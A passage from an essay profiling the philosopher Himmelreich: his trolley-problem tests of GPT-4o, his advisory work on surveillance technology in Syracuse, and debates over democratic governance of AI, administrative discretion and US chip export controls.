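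On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o would pull the lever 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version, asked the same question, would do so 14% of the time. "I find this unnerving", Himmelreich writes. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters or other software around the model, but he couldn't check because he hadn't saved the part of each response that identifies the set-up. He now advises other researchers to save it, to test several wordings on several dates, and to register their methods in advance, which he hadn't done either.

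He also acknowledges that he tested only OpenAI's models, made them answer yes or no, and can't say why they answered as they did. It is also doubtful whether trolley cases measure utilitarianism even in people, since some who would push one person to his death to save others may just care less about harming people. If the models do tend to give utilitarian answers, he worries that this tendency will spread to millions of users who ask them for advice.

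All four models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. Testing more than one wording still matters for any model, because a study with only one could have reported that GPT-4o was 14% utilitarian or 100%. Himmelreich had checked other people's computer experiments before he came to Syracuse. In 2015 he and two colleagues reran a published simulation of scientists climbing hills and traced its main result to mistakes in the code. By 2026 he could do such checks without human co-authors.

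### Watching the watchers in Syracuse

Since at least 2022, Himmelreich has also sat on a group that advises the city on surveillance. According to the City of Syracuse's *Surveillance Technology Working Group* page, the mayor appoints its 12 to 15 members from city staff and community groups. When a department wants to buy cameras or drones, for example, the public can comment, and the group then sends the mayor a recommendation.

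Its hardest case has been licence plate readers, cameras that photograph every passing car. The police wanted them at 26 sites. Himmelreich voted to recommend "qualified approval", according to *Syracuse never posted its license plate reader policy*, an article on the local news site Central Current. Two members voted against. One of them, the data analyst Mark King, wrote a dissent, quoted in Central Current's *Syracuse police exposed driver data to thousands of cops around the country*. He argued that nobody could judge the system without knowing who would supply it, and he gave Flock Safety as an example of a company known for letting police forces share data.

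The city chose Flock. In 2024 Himmelreich and two other members told Central Current that the police should keep the data for at most 15 days instead of the planned 30. He expected the police to do everything right, but warned that the vendor might have its own policies or leak data.

They were right to worry, because Flock's database had shared information from Syracuse's cameras with other clients, including federal immigration agents, according to WSYR's *Syracuse Council To Vote On License Plate Reader Switch After Data Leak* (2026). The group had tried to prevent this. It included language against sharing in its recommendation and told the police to publish their policy, according to Central Current's *Syracuse police have been searching a license plate reader database*. The police never published it. Because the group can only advise, it relied on others to enforce the conditions of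 its approval, and in this case King's objection looks better than Himmelreich's approval.

In February 2026 the city council took up proposals to drop Flock and switch to another company, Axon. The police chief, Mark Rusin, has said he will publish the policy before turning on Axon's cameras, and that his department will audit officers' searches every quarter.

Flock could keep "anonymised" data even if the contract were cancelled. Himmelreich doubts that such images can be anonymous, because "you still see the street and everything around the car". Central Current's *Why Flock will get to keep Syracuse drivers' anonymized data* reports that the company rejects such doubts and that the city's chief policy officer has defended its process as thorough.

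The group has also reviewed police drones, though the city at first said a review wasn't necessary. When the city changed its mind in December 2024, Himmelreich welcomed the decision, saying he wouldn't want drones "to fly under the radar of public input".

### Two books and a tool

Himmelreich is working on two books. The National Endowment for the Humanities, a US federal agency, gave him a two-year grant for one of them, a co-authored book on the philosophy and ethics of data science, under the title "Good Decisions: Data Science as a Moral Practice". He worries that the methods researchers use to collect, clean and model data can distort the truth without their noticing. Synthetic data, for instance, can inherit a distortion from the real data it imitates, and researchers may have no better data to check it against.

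The other book is about constitutional governance in government agencies that use algorithms. His profile at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm mentions the book and lists the limits of "ground truth" among his research interests. Ground truth means the supposedly correct answers from which a model learns, such as the auditors' findings in the unemployment study. He is also developing an AI tool to help people do better philosophy.

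## Who does he think should govern AI?

Himmelreich thinks that governments should govern AI mostly through existing institutions, and that the officials in them should be more accountable to the public. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022, in print 2023), he opposes the demand that "more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI", from design to deployment.

Despite the paper's title, Himmelreich does not object to democratic control of AI, and says the question is less whether to democratize it than how. Technology companies also use "democratizing AI" to mean making it cheap and easy to use, which isn't his subject. Lin (2024), in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, points out that he discusses only the governance of AI, and considers only direct and broad participation as a way of democratizing that governance.

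In an invented example, a state agency pays benefits to 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are cheating, and it wants to buy a model that flags likely fraud. On a strict setting, the model flags 1,000 of the cheats and 980 honest people. On a looser setting, it flags 1,600 cheats and 4,900 honest people. Somebody has to choose between the two settings or decide not to buy the model.

Those who want more participation would bring in claimants, caseworkers and perhaps other citizens before the agency signs a contract. They disagree about how much power these people should have. Many use a "ladder" that Sherry Arnstein, a writer on city planning, drew up in 1969. On its lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate citizens. Higher up, officials consult citizens but may ignore what they hear. At the top, citizens share the power to decide or hold all of it. Himmelreich would leave the decision with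 the agency and try to improve the agency.

### Does AI need a mandate of its own?

He first objects that the call for participation is poorly justified, because AI doesn't create the kind of demand for legitimacy that participation would meet. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, reconstruct his reasoning. Participation is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives and involvement in a system of cooperation could together justify it. Himmelreich argues that AI brings none of these. It coerces people only in areas that are already coercive, such as the courts. The pervasive effects come from underlying social structures, and AI neither creates nor extends systems of cooperation.

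The agency in the example had the power to cut off a claimant's money long before it had a model. If that power needs a democratic basis, the basis is the law that set up the benefit and the elected politicians who oversee the agency.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that AI does coerce people, because medicine, finance and the courts now depend on it and nobody can opt out. They concede that a single application may involve no new coercion. Their argument seems too broad, because nobody can opt out of accounting either, and few people want a citizens' panel to oversee it.

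Their argument is stronger on pervasive effects. They say nobody can attribute these to society alone, because developers build values into a system when they decide, for instance, what counts as fair. When the agency moves from the strict setting to the looser one, it puts 3,920 more honest people under suspicion, although the law hasn't changed. Himmelreich seems less certain of this point in the chapter on structural injustice that he wrote with the philosopher Désirée Lim for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He and Lim leave open how far AI is itself part of the structure of society. If it is, he can't easily attribute the effects to the structure rather than to the AI.

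In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) offer a justification that depends on none of these conditions. They think most defenders of participation rely too much on its results. If the aim is a better fraud model and experts can build one alone, such a defense gives them no reason to ask anyone else. Wielinga and Buijsman hold that listening to the people a system affects is part of treating them as equals, whether or not the system improves.

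Wielinga and Buijsman take some of their evidence from a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants didn't think the algorithm was fairer after it was explained to them, but they did after they were allowed to discuss and change the division, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman take this to show that people value having a voice, but admit that the participants may simply have learned that the division was already the best available.

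Everyone in those groups got to speak. A panel of 30 people can't give 100,000 claimants that chance, and a woman wrongly accused of fraud may not feel any more respected because a stranger spoke on her behalf. She might care more about having an official who must hear her appeal. Wielinga and Buijsman count being heard after a decision as a form of voice, so their argument supports good appeals as well as panels, and Himmelreich could accept the part about appeals.

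### Duplication and cost

Himmelreich also thinks new participatory bodies would be redundant, because they overlap with existing structures of governance. An American state agency already answers to a governor, a legislature, auditors and courts, and often has to invite public comments on its rules. If a citizens' panel also oversaw the fraud model, somebody would have to decide what happens when the panel and the legislature disagree.

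But these institutions can only oversee what they know about. Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, helped prompt this debate by calling for public deliberation about AI. Zimmermann's essay *How to really democratize AI* gives the example of German states whose police use software from the American company Palantir under bland names such as HessenData and VeRA. Zimmermann wants journalists and activists to expose such deals early enough for the public to influence them.

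That is a good reason for openness, but not for a new institution, since a state parliament could debate the contract if it knew about it. Himmelreich also accepts some public input. He said that the Syracuse surveillance group's review of police drones "will give everyone a say", as the Maxwell School reports, but that group only advises the elected mayor.

One of his objections is that participation uses a lot of resources and that this leads to injustices. If 30 people each spend six days on the fraud model, and the agency does the same for all 40 of its such systems, that takes 7,200 days. If the agency doesn't pay them, the panels will fill up with people who have the time and money to come, and not with single mothers working two jobs. If it does pay, the money has to come from somewhere, possibly from benefits.

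*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* also raises the concern that participation would be too expensive and would burden the participants, so it recommends indirect democratic oversight. It adds that AI could make it easier for people to contest decisions and deliberate together, which might lower the cost. Lin distinguishes using AI to strengthen democracy from democratizing AI. Himmelreich has also written about the former, in a 2023 handbook chapter called "Should We Automate Democracy?".

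On the other side, *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that cities already pay for public consultation on physical infrastructure and should do the same for AI systems that could cause serious harm, spending more where the risk is greater. It says the cost of consultation should be weighed against the consequences of a harmful system, including the cost of repairing the damage and the loss of public trust. Maas and Moreno Inglés would involve representative groups instead of everybody.

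These two suggestions answer much of the objection. An agency that held panels only on its three riskiest systems would need 540 days instead of 7,200. The suggestions also drop much of the position Himmelreich attacked, since hardly anyone in this exchange still defends having everyone participate in everything. Maas and Moreno Inglés say they agree with many of his objections to that idea.

### Blind spots and injustice

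Himmelreich calls the democratization of AI "morally myopic" and says it creates "popular oversights" and moral problems of its own. A panel on the fraud model would probably discuss false accusations at length. It might never consider the people who qualify for the benefit but don't apply, because the model doesn't score them and nobody would have thought to invite them.

*The urban right to AI* accepts that organised interests can capture a panel and that local discussions can repeat the exclusions of the society around them. To counter this, it proposes training for the participants and explicit rules of procedure. It also proposes that residents decide on objectives, limits and acceptable risks, while experts work out the details. For example, the panel would decide how many honest people the agency may investigate for each cheat it catches, and a statistician would find the setting that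 achieves this. This works when the moral question comes down to one number, but less well when the question is hidden in the data, for instance because past investigators recorded honest mistakes as fraud.

Zimmermann answers the broader complaint that democracies make bad decisions by arguing that control by company boards and a technological elite is worse. That may be true, but Himmelreich isn't proposing to leave AI to company boards. In the fraud case, the choice is between a public agency with a panel and one without. Zimmermann's argument is stronger for AI that companies develop and sell to the public. There, better administration will achieve little unless a law first gives some agency power over the company.

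Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight "traps", common sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken. They acknowledge that democratization may have real drawbacks, but warn against dismissing it too early.

The deepest disagreement is about injustice, which moves many people to call for democratization. Himmelreich thinks participation is the wrong response to it, both in theory and in practice, because democracy is "not well-equipped" to deal with injustice and oppression. In the example, most voters don't claim the benefit, and they might well prefer the setting that puts 4,900 honest people under suspicion.

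Lin finds that some forms of democratization could reduce structural injustice while others could entrench it. The idea of structural injustice comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young and covers wrongs that arise when many people each do something apparently reasonable. For example, an algorithm widely used in American hospitals gave fewer resources to Black patients, although the engineers may have thought they were using the best data they had and the doctors were only following its suggestions. Lin also warns of "democracy washing", in which calling a practice democratic protects it from scrutiny.

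Wielinga and Buijsman also draw on Young, who holds that the main forms of injustice are domination and oppression, and that a just society lets people help determine the conditions under which they act. If she is right, an agency that shuts claimants out wrongs them even if it chooses a sensible setting. This is a better reply to Himmelreich than any prediction about results, because he treats participation as a means to justice, while Young considers it part of justice. Her view also helps decide whom to include, since the people with a claim to be heard are those the system governs. The agency should therefore ask claimants before it asks a random sample of voters.

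Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that people who take part in designing an AI system usually have no power to refuse it. They want participation to have "teeth", and suggest new regulation, outside audits and other forms of ownership for AI. Like Himmelreich, they are more interested in institutions than in how many people take part, but they would change who owns the technology as well as who administers it.

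### Better officials

Himmelreich's alternative is to make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic. He returned to these parts, known as the administrative state, in a 2025 book chapter, "Democracy and the AI-Augmented Administrative State", and they are the subject of a 2026–27 project funded by the Swedish Research Council. The project's main idea, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *How AI transforms democratic governance*, is "distributed discretion". Discretion is an official's freedom to decide within the law, and Himmelreich holds that it is spread over several layers, including technical infrastructure, system design, legal decisions and the ways citizens can contest the result.

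All four appear in the fraud case. The company that hosts the model may decide when to update it. The designer picks a setting, and may choose one that catches 600 more cheats but also flags 3,920 more innocent people. The agency's lawyers decide whether a late form counts as fraud, and a claimant who appeals can have the decision overturned. To make this more democratic, the agency could publish its error rates, ask the legislature to approve the trade-off, and give the official who hears appeals the power to suspend the model. A panel might choose a wiser setting, but it would disband afterwards, while the agency will still be there when the company changes the model a year later.

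All this relies heavily on officials, which is surprising because Himmelreich co-wrote "Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil" (2021) with Matthew Young, Justin Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim. The public administration scholars Guy Adams and Danny Balfour use "administrative evil" to mean serious harm that people do in ordinary official work, often without seeing anything wrong with it. The article puts forward six propositions about how AI might make such harm more likely or prevent it. A fraud unit could easily cause such harm if a model flags a name, a clerk sends a letter and payments stop, with everyone following the procedure.

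In his current project, Himmelreich views the professional civil service as an "epistemic check", a source of knowledge that can correct other parts of a democracy, and asks what happens to this check as governments automate. The Roosevelt Institute notes in its work on AI and government workers that caseworkers are the people the public meets when applying for food aid or unemployment pay. A caseworker may notice that an alleged fraud is a mistyped date, but she is much less likely to notice if the agency judges her by how many fraud flags she clears in an hour.

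So his two positions are compatible if officials keep the time and authority to overrule the model. But if administrative evil is hard to see from inside, better officials won't always be enough, and someone outside has to be able to point it out. Courts and journalists can do some of this. Claimants could too, which is a reason to give them a role in governing AI, though this is a much more modest claim than the demand Himmelreich set out to refute.

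### Export controls and Biden's order

In his comments on national policy, Himmelreich also favors administrative procedure. In November 2024 he told The Register, a technology news site, that the Biden administration was partly to blame for the likely end of its 2023 executive order on AI. The order contained requirements about "equity" and referred to earlier action on racial equity. The Maxwell School's *Himmelreich Speaks to The Register About Biden's 2023 Executive Order on AI* (2024) quotes him as saying that the order might have survived as technocratic policy, without "terms to which the Republican administration is allergic".

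Donald Trump repealed the order in January 2025, on the day he took office. Fortune (2025) gives some support to Himmelreich's diagnosis, since Trump's adviser Elon Musk had been warning against "woke AI". But Trump had long promised to cancel Biden's AI policy, and a nonprofit that follows the subject said his top priority was to out-innovate the rest of the world. He might therefore have repealed even a dull order. The advice is also a little odd coming from Himmelreich, who argues in his study of unemployment insurance that seemingly technical choices are choices about public values, though he may have meant it only as a tactic.

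In 2025 he wrote about American export controls in *Silicon Borders*, published in The Cairo Review. He describes AI infrastructure as chips, data, large models and the cloud services that deliver them. He thinks it tends towards a natural monopoly, a market that a single provider can serve most cheaply. Developing GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, while serving one more user costs almost nothing. The United States can therefore use this infrastructure as a "chokepoint". It began to restrict exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and a later rule, which the Trump administration rescinded, limited exports to all but 18 countries. Himmelreich considers cloud access the most effective chokepoint because a company can shut off a service, whereas chips can't be recalled once they reach China.

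He gives three reasons why such "silicon borders" may be unjust, each from a different political philosopher:

- Trade should offer everyone fair gains (Aaron James), and the borders put developing countries at a further disadvantage.
- Coercion has to be compatible with equal respect for persons (Laura Valentini), and the powerful are restricting access on their own terms.
- Economies that depend on one another owe each other a fair share of essential resources (Charles Beitz), and AI is becoming one.

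He weighs this against the national security case for the controls, which is that rivals could use AI for weapons or espionage, and that an American lead of a few years would provide a "cushion" for developing the technology safely. He is unconvinced. He argues that claims of justice may be too strict to weigh against other interests, and that the controls may not work, since companies get round them and they give China more reason to build its own chips. One of his examples, Nvidia's H20 chip, is weak. Nvidia designed it to comply with the rules, and getting companies to sell a slower chip in place of a faster one is roughly what the rules are meant to achieve.

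He would keep some controls on access, but he recommends limiting them to truly strategic technology and auditing whether they achieve their aims. He also advises countries in the Middle East and North Africa to pool their resources and improve their institutions.

In 2022 he denied that AI brings new coercion or draws people into new cooperation, and in this essay he appeals to both. The two positions can be reconciled, because the 2022 paper is about AI systems that somebody uses on people, while the essay is about governments and companies that withhold AI from them. But he considers it coercive when private companies dictate the terms of access, and it is hard to see why that kind of power needs no democratic basis. His remedy, a more democratic Department of Commerce, can't provide that basis for people abroad, because the department would answer to Americans and the Lebanese programmer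 who loses access has no vote in the United States.

In his public remarks, he worries mostly about surveillance and the abuse of power. He told one interviewer that a world in which machines monitor people's facial expressions and set norms for them would be like an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. In "Silicon Borders" he warns that state power "can metastasize", and that a government with sweeping control over AI infrastructure could use it for economic coercion or domestic surveillance. His recent press comments on the Maxwell School's news page do not address superintelligence or catastrophic risk. He comes closest to the subject when he discusses the "cushion", where he replies that feeling in crisis often clouds people's thinking.
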